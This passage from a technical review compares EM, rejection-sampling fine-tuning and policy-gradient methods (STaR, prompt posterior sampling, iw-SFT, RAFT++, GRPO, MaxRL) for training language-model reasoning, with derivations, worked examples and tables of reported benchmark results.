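| Gemma-2-9B | 80.1 | 87.6 | 89.7 | 41.5 | 47.5 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.6 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 30.0 |

BRiTE beat rejection sampling in all eight comparisons, by 0.8 to 5.0 points. The consistency is encouraging, but the smallest gains are within the sampling error of the tests. Zhong and colleagues say that BRiTE showed no significant advantage over methods such as rejection sampling here, which they attribute to the small datasets and the models' earlier fine-tuning. They also prove that the gap to the best possible log-probability shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds, but the proof requires a concave objective, which a neural network does not have.

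### Revealing the answer every time

Lee and colleagues instead dropped the attempt to match the posterior closely. Their method, prompt posterior sampling, tells the model the correct answer to every question and asks it to explain and justify that answer. It keeps the outputs that end in the correct answer and fine-tunes the model on them using the prompt without the hint. The method uses STaR's second step, in which the model is given the correct answer, but skips the first, in which the model tries each question without it.

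They compared it with STaR, a single unhinted attempt per question, and up to five unhinted attempts. The models were Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, both already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The questions came from three multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC, MMLU and OpenBookQA, with 2,000 training and 2,000 separate test questions from each. Training ran for five rounds. In each round, every sampler produced at most one accepted rationale per question, and the latest model trained once on these rationales.

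With every sampler, accuracy rose over the rounds and then levelled off. Prompt posterior sampling reached the highest accuracy on both models. STaR always accepted the most training examples because it prompts the model without the hint first, then with the hint if that attempt fails, so the amount of data cannot explain the result. The two methods differ only when the model's unhinted attempt succeeds. STaR then trains on that attempt, while prompt posterior sampling trains on a hinted rationale. In this experiment, replacing exact posterior samples with hinted ones improved the model.

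The EM derivation does not predict this. Lee and colleagues support their method with a lower bound on the expected reward, but the bound as they state it cannot show which sampler is better. It holds for any sampler, because the expected reward is never negative and the average of log-probabilities on the other side is never positive.

One possible explanation is that when a question has four options, many correct unhinted outputs are lucky guesses with poor reasoning. A hinted rationale supports the right option from the start, so it may contain more relevant facts, even if the model would not have produced them without the hint. Lee and colleagues did not grade the rationales, so their experiment cannot confirm this.

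### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Other researchers have rejected hints because of the reasoning they produce. Singh and colleagues left them out of ReST-EM after preliminary experiments in which hints led to many more solutions with correct answers but incorrect reasoning. Yao and colleagues report that models often followed a wrong line of reasoning and then gave the correct answer anyway. Both groups worked on problems such as competition mathematics, where the model must construct its answer instead of choosing from a list.

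A filter that keeps only rationales with correct answers catches more faulty reasoning when there are more possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of attempts and otherwise picks an answer at random. With four options, it guesses correctly on another 20%, so half of the accepted rationales are faulty. If the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, only 0.4% of the accepted rationales are faulty. Phan and colleagues found correct answers with bad rationales much less often on GSM8K, which has numerical answers, than on BIG-Bench Hard.

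Some flawed rationales still pass the filter when the answer is a number. One GSM8K question says that Bobbie's surname, minus two letters, is twice as long as "Grey", and that Samantha's surname is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. Bobbie's surname therefore has $2 \times 4 + 2 = 10$ letters and Samantha's has 7. The model counted five letters in "Grey" instead of four, doubled this to ten and forgot to add the two letters back. The errors cancelled out, so the filter accepted the rationale.

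Having many possible answers makes a lucky guess unlikely, but a hint removes that protection because the model can copy a number as easily as a multiple-choice letter. Phan and colleagues saw a consistent result on GSM8K. When they filled TRICE's memory with rationales written with the answer in the prompt, the model learned more slowly and performed worse, so they used rationales written without it.

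Multiple-choice tests may also fail to reveal the damage, since a model can often choose the right option without written reasoning. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, training on answers without rationales scored 70.4% on BIG-Bench Hard, about 6 points below the best version of TRICE, but the gap on GSM8K was 58 points. If hinted training taught a model to write persuasive but useless rationales, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test might barely change. All three of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks are multiple choice, so their result does not show that hints would work for mathematics.

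Zelikman and colleagues saw the same danger without hints. When they raised STaR's sampling temperature to 0.5 or 0.7, the model reached more correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and training on these samples made the model worse. In arithmetic, its written working became meaningless. Phan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 and saw no such harm on most tasks, perhaps because their model was much stronger. The higher temperature fits EM better, but a weak model may do better with less varied samples.

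Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for CommonsenseQA questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationales above the original model's than the reverse. The trained model's rationales therefore seemed more convincing to readers, though a convincing rationale can still be wrong. The study did not separate the effect of hints.

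### Traits that pass the filter

A hint can also change a rationale's style or approach without affecting the answer. If a trait is equally common in correct and incorrect outputs, filtering by correctness leaves its frequency unchanged. Suppose 5% of a model's unhinted rationales begin with an answer and then justify it, and the hint raises this to 60%. The filter keeps these rationales at the same rate as the others, so fine-tuning teaches the model to write this way without the hint, even though every answer in the training set is correct.

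It is correct to remove the hint before training. The M-step needs to raise the probability of the rationale given only the question, because the model will not have the answer when someone uses it. The error comes from treating the hinted samples as if they came from the unhinted model. Exact EM would correct this with importance weights. In the example, rationales with the trait would get a weight of 0.05/0.60 and the others 0.95/0.40, which brings the trait back to 5%.

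In an example from Lee and colleagues, the trained model seems to have picked up a trait from the hinted prompt. Their standard prompt instructs the model to discuss all four options in order. Before training, the model did this for a question about how broken bones heal, and chose "adaptation". After five rounds of prompt posterior sampling, it justified "cell division", the correct answer, without mentioning the other three options. The hinted prompt called for a justification of one answer, and the trained model wrote one even when the prompt called for a comparison. Lee and colleagues regard the shorter reasoning as an improvement, and here it led to the right answer. But the model had also stopped following an instruction, which a filter that checks only the answer cannot detect.

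Such transfer is likely because the loss covers every token in the rationale. Phan and colleagues suggest that specifying how someone expresses an argument takes far more information than specifying the argument itself. They offer this as a reason why training on human rationales did worse than TRICE on GSM8K. Training on hinted rationales could likewise teach the model much more about writing justifications than about finding answers.

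STaR tests the effect of changing the prompt between sampling and training. Zelikman and colleagues sampled rationales for CommonsenseQA with worked examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned with or without those examples. Removing the examples lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 60.9% in the version that never revealed the correct answer in the prompt, and from 72.5% to 69.9% in the version that used the answer as a hint. Including the examples when sampling in later rounds also kept the model's rationales closer to the examples' style.

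Looking more closely at the training data may not reveal which rationales are faulty. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that when the verifier in reinforcement learning sometimes accepts wrong outputs, the training record cannot identify the correct ones, even if it includes every sample, label, probability and gradient. An answer checker is this kind of verifier if a correct output must also contain sound reasoning. To find the faulty rationales, a developer needs evidence from outside the training loop, such as expert checks of the individual steps.

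## EM Policy Gradient and the link to policy-gradient reinforcement learning

EM and REINFORCE move the parameters in the same direction if a developer takes only one gradient step on each batch sampled from the current model. The directions differ only when training takes several steps on the same batch, as in fine-tuning on a dataset. The comparison shows what rejection-sampling fine-tuning leaves out relative to methods such as GRPO, and several experiments have measured how much this lowers performance.

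### The shared gradient

Take one prompt with rewards between 0 and 1, and use the reward itself as the weight, so that the probability of success equals the expected reward $J(\theta)$. The M-step maximizes

$$M(\theta) = \sum_y q_t(y)\log p_\theta(y\mid x), \qquad q_t(y) = \frac{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,r(y)}{J(\theta_t)}.$$

At the current parameters $\theta_t$, the gradient of this objective is

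$$\nabla M(\theta_t) = \frac{1}{J(\theta_t)}\sum_y p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x) = \frac{\nabla J(\theta_t)}{J(\theta_t)} = \nabla\log J(\theta_t).$$

The sum in the middle is the REINFORCE gradient. The evidence lower bound equals $\log J$ at $\theta_t$ and never exceeds it, so the two have the same gradient there.

For example, suppose a model gives its only correct output a probability of 0.30, and its single parameter is the log-odds of that output. The gradient of the expected reward is $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. The M-step objective is the log-probability of the correct output, and its gradient is 0.7, which is 0.21 divided by 0.30. With one prompt, this division changes only the size of the step, but with several prompts it also changes each prompt's relative weight in the gradient.

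### Several steps on the same samples

After the first step, the model no longer matches the distribution that produced the samples. The policy gradient at the new parameters can still use the old samples if each one carries an importance weight:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_t}}\left[w_\theta(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right], \qquad w_\theta(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}.$$

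The M-step gradient, multiplied by the constant $J(\theta_t)$, is the same expression without $w_\theta(y)$.

In the earlier example with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, one exact M-step moves the probabilities of A, B and C from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.41, 0.29, 0.29). The M-step gradient is then zero, so more M-step training on the batch changes nothing. The importance weights are now 0.59, 1.47 and 2.94, and training on the same samples with these weights would still raise the probability of C relative to A. Multiplying each old sample's reward by its importance weight gives the reward-weighted distribution of the current model, up to a constant. Importance weighting therefore works like a new E-step without new samples.

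However, the weights of long outputs can vary enormously, as they did for hinted rationales, so a few outputs can dominate the gradient. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that such weights can have high variance when the two distributions are far apart. PPO and GRPO reduce the problem by clipping a separate ratio for each token. Once a token in a well-scored output has become, for example, 20% more likely, the update stops raising its probability. EM avoids the noise by omitting the weights, but then it needs new samples to keep improving.

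### A bound on the expected reward itself

The evidence lower bound concerns the logarithm of the expected reward. A second derivation bounds the expected reward directly, using the inequality

$$w \geq 1 + \log w,$$

which holds for every positive $w$ and is an equality only at $w=1$. Setting $w$ to the importance weight, multiplying by the non-negative reward and averaging over samples from $p_{\theta_t}$ gives

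$$
\begin{aligned}
J(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_t}}[w_\theta(y)\,r(y)] \\
&\geq J(\theta_t) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_t}}[r(y)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_t}}[r(y)\log p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)].
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the middle term depends on $\theta$, and it is the M-step objective times $J(\theta_t)$. Any rise in the reward-weighted log-likelihood therefore raises the expected reward by at least as much. In the three-output example, the M-step raises the reward-weighted log-likelihood by 0.072, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.412, and the actual value is 0.52.

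For a single prompt, the evidence lower bound guarantees slightly more, 0.420 here. But averaging the second bound over prompts gives a guarantee for the average pass rate. In the earlier example of a model that answers "yes" to every question with the same probability, one round of EM on the sum of logarithms lowered the average pass rate from 0.70 to 0.63. If every correct sample counts equally, as in the second bound, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.90 to 0.96 and the average pass rate rises to 0.73.

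The first and last terms of the bound are constants, so a developer who only wants the best $\theta$ can ignore them. Lee and colleagues leave them out of the bound they print, yet describe it as tight when the sampler matches the model. It is tight only with the constants. If the only correct output has probability 0.30, their right-hand side is $0.3\log 0.3 = -0.36$, while the expected reward is 0.30. For a general sampler $q$, the missing terms are

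$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)\log q(y)].$$

These differ between samplers, so anyone using the bound to compare samplers, as Lee and colleagues set out to do, has to keep them.

### Xu's EM Policy Gradient

Xu turned the EM derivation into a training algorithm, EM Policy Gradient, in April 2025 and rewrote the paper in August 2026. Each round works as follows:

1. Sample outputs for a batch of prompts from the current model.
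2. Score them with the verifier and subtract a baseline, a reference level of reward.
3. Update the model to make each output more or less likely in proportion to the result, without importance weights or clipping.
4. Draw new samples from the updated model.

With only one gradient step per batch, the algorithm would be REINFORCE with a baseline. Xu describes it as off-policy, which means it can also learn from samples drawn before the latest update.

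Xu compared EM Policy Gradient with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH Hard, a set of difficult competition problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Xu reports results comparable to or better than GRPO's. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it scored 95.2% on GSM8K against 94.0% for GRPO, but GRPO led on MATH Hard with 81.6% against 80.8%. These differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

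Another GRPO run collapsed to an accuracy of 0.4%. The collapse may indicate that GRPO is sensitive to its settings, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm reaches higher accuracy when both train successfully. GRPO can train models of this family. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, used it to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 41.3% to 81.3% on a 500-problem sample of MATH.

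EM Policy Gradient also produced shorter outputs than GRPO. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model settled at about 120 to 180 tokens per output, compared with 200 to 500 for GRPO. On MATH Hard, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used 400 to 600 tokens, compared with 700 to 900. The usual GRPO loss may explain part of the difference, because it divides each output's contribution by the output's length, so a long wrong answer receives a weaker penalty per token than a short one.

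### Why a baseline breaks the proof

The proof that EM never lowers the expected reward works only for nonnegative weights. Subtracting a baseline $b$ makes the weight negative for every output whose reward is below $b$. Multiplying $w \geq 1+\log w$ by a negative number reverses the inequality, and the evidence lower bound would require the logarithm of a negative number. Xu's monotonic guarantee therefore covers the idealized EM procedure but not the algorithm with a baseline.

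On the first step, the baseline does no harm. The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over a model's own samples, which is also why TRICE could subtract its control variate. On later steps the samples come from an older model, and the objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_t}}\left[(r(y)-b)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_t}}\left[r(y)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\theta_t}\,\|\,p_\theta) + \text{constant}.$$

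A positive baseline thus adds a bonus for moving away from the model that produced the samples. The bonus is unbounded because the divergence goes to infinity as the probability of any sampled output approaches zero.

Suppose outputs A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The expected reward is 0.30. Without a baseline, one exact M-step raises it to 0.67. With the expected reward as the baseline, the total weights (probability times adjusted reward) are −0.15 for A, 0.08 for B and 0.07 for C. If each output has its own adjustable score and training continues on the same samples, the expected reward climbs to 0.58 and then falls towards 0.50. B has a larger total weight than C because it started with a higher probability, so its probability eventually approaches 1.

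New samples would correct this, because C's weight would grow as C became more common. Importance weights would also correct it. A developer who uses a baseline without new samples or importance weights has to stop training on each batch early enough to avoid the problem.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that removing the negative examples gives the objective an upper bound and prevents catastrophic failures, but also keeps the model closer to the distribution that produced the samples. This limits how much the model can improve before it needs new samples.

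### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, put the importance weights back while still training only on successes. They start from the bound on expected reward and point out that it becomes looser as the model moves away from the reference distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that produced the data. Their method, iw-SFT, introduces a second distribution $q$, a slightly older copy of the model in training, and maximizes

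$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}^+}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\log p_\theta(y)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}^+$ contains the successful samples. The bound becomes exact as $q$ approaches $p_\theta$, but the weights become noisier, so Qin and Springenberg clip or smooth them.

The paper illustrates the method with a two-lever machine. The left lever pays out half the time and the right one always does. A player who pulls each equally often collects twice as many successes with the right lever. Fine-tuning on these successes gives a policy that pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. With importance weights, training on the same data ends with a policy that always pulls the right lever.

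Qin and Springenberg conclude that ordinary filtered fine-tuning cannot learn from failures and that their weights recover this information. But iw-SFT doesn't train on failures either. It learns that the left lever is worse from the successes alone, because the reference policy tried both levers equally often and the ratio of successes therefore reflects the ratio of success rates. Ordinary EM would reach the same policy with fresh samples. A second round raises the average reward to 0.90 and a third to 0.94, so the shortfall in this example comes from stopping after one round.

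The language-model experiments used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 1,000 curated reasoning texts. The table shows scores, in percent, for iw-SFT and for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
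| Ordinary fine-tuning | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| iw-SFT, weights per output | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

The ten-point gain on AIME is three more correct answers out of 30. Xiong and colleagues left this test out of their own comparison because its results were so noisy.

The link to the theory is also weak here because a Gemini model wrote the reasoning texts. Correct weights would require Gemini's probabilities, which Qin and Springenberg did not have, so they used the model from before fine-tuning as the reference. These weights are larger for texts that have become more likely during training, and they do not correct for the texts having come from Gemini.

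The gains in simulated robot control were smaller. On a kitchen task, the weights raised the average score from 58.2 to 61.8, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 4.1 over three runs. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a per-token version of iw-SFT on language models and found that it behaved much like the paper's own method during training but ended with worse results.

### What failed samples contribute

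With a binary reward and unlimited samples, discarding failures does not change the policy gradient, because an output with a reward of zero adds nothing to the average. Raising the probability of correct outputs also lowers the probability of incorrect ones, since the total must stay at one. Training on failures can therefore help only when samples are limited or reused.

Xiong and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In every iteration, RAFT, their version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, continues from the latest model and draws four new samples for each of 1,024 prompts. RAFT++ adds per-token importance weights and clipping but still trains only on correct outputs. Their version of REINFORCE uses a reward of +1 for a correct output and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives average percent accuracy on three mathematics tests.

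| Method | Trains on failures | Weights and clipping | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | no | no | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | no | yes | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | yes | yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | yes | yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | yes | yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within 0.2 points of GRPO on Qwen and 0.8 on Llama without training on any failed outputs. Plain RAFT trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama, so most of its deficit came from lacking importance weights and clipping. Clipping was essential, because adding importance weights alone gave worse results than plain RAFT.

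RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, had dropped much more quickly. Xiong and colleagues conclude that failed samples help a model keep exploring. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%, the entropy of the Llama model stabilized and RAFT++ improved in the later stages, so training on failures is not the only way to slow the loss of entropy.

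Chance may explain part of this loss. Suppose a model solves a problem by two equally likely approaches, both always correct. In a set of four samples, one approach comes up more often than the other 62.5% of the time, and RAFT then makes that approach more likely. The next samples come from this shifted model, so over many iterations one approach can disappear. GRPO gives all four outputs a score of zero, since none is better than the group's average, so the model doesn't change.

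When all four outputs for a prompt are wrong, REINFORCE with a reward of −1 lowers the probability of all of them, with no correct output to reinforce. Removing these prompts gave REINFORCE its largest improvement, while removing prompts with only correct outputs helped little. Reinforce-Rej, which removes both kinds of prompt, scored 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama, about the same as GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, barely helped.

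Xiong and colleagues infer that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts with only wrong outputs. But subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives those prompts zero weight, and in their own experiments REINFORCE with only this change did not earn a higher reward and drifted further from the original model. Removing a prompt, unlike giving it zero weight, also increases the other prompts' share of the batch average. This may matter, or the differences in results may partly reflect chance.

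Failures can also enter training without negative weights. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, which models incorrect outputs through an "implicit negative policy". One way to construct such a policy uses the fact that a model's distribution is a mixture of its correct and incorrect outputs. If the pass rate is $S$ and $p_\theta$ is the new model of the correct outputs, the incorrect ones must follow

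$$p^-_\theta(y) = \frac{p_{\theta_t}(y) - S\,p_\theta(y)}{1-S}.$$

Training can then maximize $\log p_\theta$ on the correct samples and $\log p^-_\theta$ on the incorrect ones. The second term lowers the probability of incorrect samples under the new model. Unlike a plain negative weight, it has an upper limit for each output, reached when $p_\theta(y)$ is zero.

Developers can also combine GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), which describes a reasoning model for recommendations, reports that GRPO makes inefficient use of rare correct outputs and that models trained with it tend to lose useful behaviour between updates. The model's developers first trained a specialist model for each domain with GRPO, then sampled from the specialists, filtered the outputs and fine-tuned a single model on them. In the GRPO stage, giving failed samples less weight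 helped keep training stable.

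## Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning: how much each prompt counts

Dividing a prompt's REINFORCE gradient by its pass rate gives the EM gradient. When there are many prompts, this division determines how strongly training favours hard prompts over easy ones. Training on every correct sample with equal weight omits the division. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) restores it, and the resulting models solved more problems when allowed several attempts.

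### Two objectives behind one recipe

Write $S_x(\theta)$ for the pass rate on prompt $x$. With $n$ prompts, EM can maximize either of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_x \log S_x(\theta) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_x S_x(\theta)\right).$$

Maximizing the average log pass rate, on the left, maximizes the probability that the model solves every prompt with one attempt at each. The expression on the right is the log-probability of solving one prompt chosen at random. Since the logarithm is increasing, maximizing this expression also maximizes the average pass rate.

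To maximize the average log pass rate, EM treats a success on every prompt as the observed data. Each prompt has its own reward-weighted distribution, which sums to one, and the M-step maximizes

$$\sum_x \frac{1}{S_x(\theta_t)}\sum_y p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

To maximize the average pass rate, EM treats a single success on an unknown prompt as the observed data, so both the prompt and the output are hidden. A success is more likely to have come from an easy prompt, and Bayes' rule weights each prompt-output pair by $p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,s(x,y)$. The normalizing constant is the same for all pairs, so it doesn't affect the best parameters. The M-step is therefore the expression above without the factor $1/S_x(\theta_t)$.

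Singh and colleagues start from the log-probability of success on each prompt, which gives the version with the factor, but their simplified update drops it. Because the factor differs between prompts, the simplified update is exact EM for the average pass rate, not for their original objective. This need not be a disadvantage, because test accuracy is itself an average pass rate. In the earlier example of a model that answers "yes" to every question with the same probability, one round without the factor raised the average pass rate, while one round with it lowered the rate.

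### Pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1

Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and a developer draws 100 samples for each. The verifier accepts about 90 samples for the first prompt and 10 for the second. If every accepted sample counts equally, the easy prompt has nine times the weight of the hard one. Dividing each sample's weight by its prompt's pass rate makes the two prompts count equally. In ordinary fine-tuning, a developer can get nearly the same effect by dividing each correct output's loss by the number of correct outputs for its prompt, or by keeping one correct output per prompt, as STaR and TRICE do.

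ReST-EM's cap of 10 solutions from 32 samples falls in between, at about 3 to 1. Below a pass rate of about 0.3, the model seldom produces more than 10 correct solutions, so prompts count in proportion to their pass rates. Well above 0.3, nearly every prompt reaches the cap and counts the same.

A prompt's share of the gradient differs from its share of the samples, because a correct output that is already likely produces only a small gradient. If each prompt has one correct output and its own log-odds parameter, a sample contributes a gradient of 0.1 on the easy prompt and 0.9 on the hard one, so nine easy samples contribute as much as one hard sample. The two prompts get equal gradients without the division, but the hard prompt's gradient is nine times as large with it.

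The choice between maximizing the average pass rate and the average log pass rate matters most when raising the pass rate on one prompt lowers it on another. Suppose a model must answer "yes" with the same probability to two prompts, whose right answers are "yes" and "no", and that this probability starts at 0.9. The average pass rate is 0.5 whatever the probability of "yes", and EM for the average pass rate leaves the model unchanged. EM for the average log pass rate gives both right answers equal weight and lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.5. The average pass rate is still 0.5, but the average pass@10 rises from 0.83 to 0.999.

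### The log pass rate as a sum of pass@k terms

The gain in pass@10 is no accident. Tajwar and colleagues expand the logarithm of a prompt's pass rate $p$ as

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ samples all fail, or one minus pass@k. Taking gradients gives

$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k.$$

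The first term is the gradient of the pass rate, the only term REINFORCE follows. The later terms reward solving the problem at least once in two attempts, in three, and so on. Since the gradient of pass@k is $k(1-p)^{k-1}\nabla_\theta p$, the terms weight $\nabla_\theta p$ by $1, (1-p), (1-p)^2, \ldots$, which add up to $1/p$. The first term therefore contributes 90% of the total at a pass rate of 0.9, but only 10% at 0.1.

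A developer with a limited number of samples cannot estimate all these terms. The method, MaxRL, keeps the first $T$ of them, with $T$ set by the number of samples $N$:

1. Draw $N$ outputs for each prompt from the current model.
2. Count the correct ones, $K$. If there are none, skip the prompt.
3. Average $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the $K$ correct outputs.
4. Average the results over the prompts, take one gradient step and sample again.

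REINFORCE adds up the same gradients but divides by $N$ instead of $K$. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, on average, dividing by $K$ gives exactly the sum of the first $N$ terms. Whenever there is at least one success, the correct outputs are exact samples from the reward-weighted distribution, so their average gradient has the expected value $\nabla_\theta \log p$. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so the overall expected value is

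$$\left(1-(1-p)^N\right)\nabla_\theta\log p = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta p = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k.$$

Drawing more samples gives REINFORCE a less noisy estimate of the same gradient, while in MaxRL it also moves the objective closer to the log pass rate. The same is true of raising the limit $M$ on attempts when sampling until the first success. Each prompt then contributes one exact posterior sample with probability $1-(1-p)^M$, so the expected gradient is the same as for MaxRL with $M$ samples. Removing the limit would give the full log pass rate, but hard prompts would need many attempts.

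In practice, the method also subtracts a baseline, so each output's weight is its reward divided by the prompt's mean reward, minus one. If 2 of 16 outputs are correct, each correct output has weight 7 and each wrong one has weight −1. GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation instead of the mean, would give them weights of about 2.6 and −0.4. Skipping prompts without a success keeps the baseline from averaging to zero, which removes the last term and leaves the first $N-1$.

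### Weight functions

All these methods follow a gradient of the form $w(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$, averaged over prompts, and differ only in the weight $w(p)$. The table shows the weights for 16 samples per prompt.

| Objective | $w(p)$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | $1$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| MaxRL, 16 terms | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
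| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 10.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, since changing the learning rate can offset a constant factor. MaxRL gives a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 about 7 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.9, compared with 9 times for maximum likelihood. As the pass rate approaches zero, MaxRL's weight approaches 16, while maximum likelihood's grows without limit. GRPO's formula assumes that the mean and standard deviation are known exactly. When they are estimated from 16 samples, GRPO's weight is about 2.8 at pass rates of both 0.1 and 0.9.

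In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) had already described these algorithms as maximizing the average of an increasing function $h(p)$, whose derivative is the weight. For REINFORCE, $h(p)$ is $p$. For rejection sampling, it is close to $\log p$, and for GRPO it is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. They also derived the exact function for rejection sampling with any finite number of samples, which equals MaxRL's objective plus a constant. Tajwar and colleagues add the experiments and the interpretation in terms of pass@k.

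### Experiments from ImageNet to Qwen3

The four experiments compare MaxRL with GRPO and RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that uses the mean reward of a prompt's other samples as the baseline. Every method takes one gradient step per batch of samples, so importance weights and clipping have no effect.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, allows a direct comparison with maximum likelihood because a classifier gives an explicit probability for the correct label. Standard supervised training maximizes the logarithm of this probability exactly. Tajwar and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier this way and also from rewards alone, by sampling a label and giving a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 otherwise. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched supervised training. REINFORCE made almost no progress from the low initial pass rate, even with many samples. If the correct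 label has a probability of 0.001, the gradient of this probability with respect to the classifier's score for that label is also about 0.001, while the gradient of its logarithm is close to 1.

The second experiment trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters to find paths through mazes. Training ran for 9,000 steps of 256 mazes from a set of a million, so each maze appeared only two or three times on average and memorization was unlikely. At every $k$ tested, MaxRL with 4 samples per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

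In the GSM8K experiment, a language model with 360 million parameters trained on the same problems for up to 50 epochs (passes through the training set). RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 epochs. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, overtook them around epoch 30 and was still improving at the end. All three raised pass@1, but only MaxRL kept pass@k above the original model's for much of the training.

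The largest models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 samples per problem for 1,000 steps. MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's on four mathematics tests. Its pass@k was higher than both the GRPO model's and the untrained model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. The GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k as the MaxRL models.

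This saving depends on a perfect verifier that picks out the correct sample. Tajwar and colleagues suggest programming and formal proofs as tasks with strong verifiers. Even a small error rate matters on hard problems. If the pass rate is 0.01 and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong, however many samples the user draws. Without a verifier, a user who draws 100 answers can't tell which one is correct, so the relevant comparison is pass@1, where the advantage over GRPO was smaller.

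### Why pass@k falls under GRPO

In the Qwen3 experiment, GRPO raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k at large $k$. This can happen when training makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve and less likely to solve the others. Tajwar and colleagues found that GRPO and RLOO pushed the pass rates of individual prompts towards 0 or 1, while MaxRL kept them more spread out. If every pass rate were 0 or 1, extra attempts would never help, so pass@k would equal pass@1. In the maze experiment, pass@k and pass@1 were almost equal for GRPO and RLOO.

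Tajwar and colleagues conjecture that one cause is GRPO's weight function, which rises again as the pass rate approaches 1. At a pass rate of 0.99, a prompt has a weight of about 10, the same as at 0.01. With one correct output and a log-odds parameter, the prompt's gradient is 0.099 under GRPO, compared with 0.010 under either expected reward or maximum likelihood. GRPO therefore makes larger updates on problems the model almost always solves, which could come at the expense of hard ones if the dataset contains many easy problems. This cannot be the whole explanation, because RLOO, whose weight is constant, also lost pass@k on GSM8K. Too little weight on hard prompts would explain both cases.

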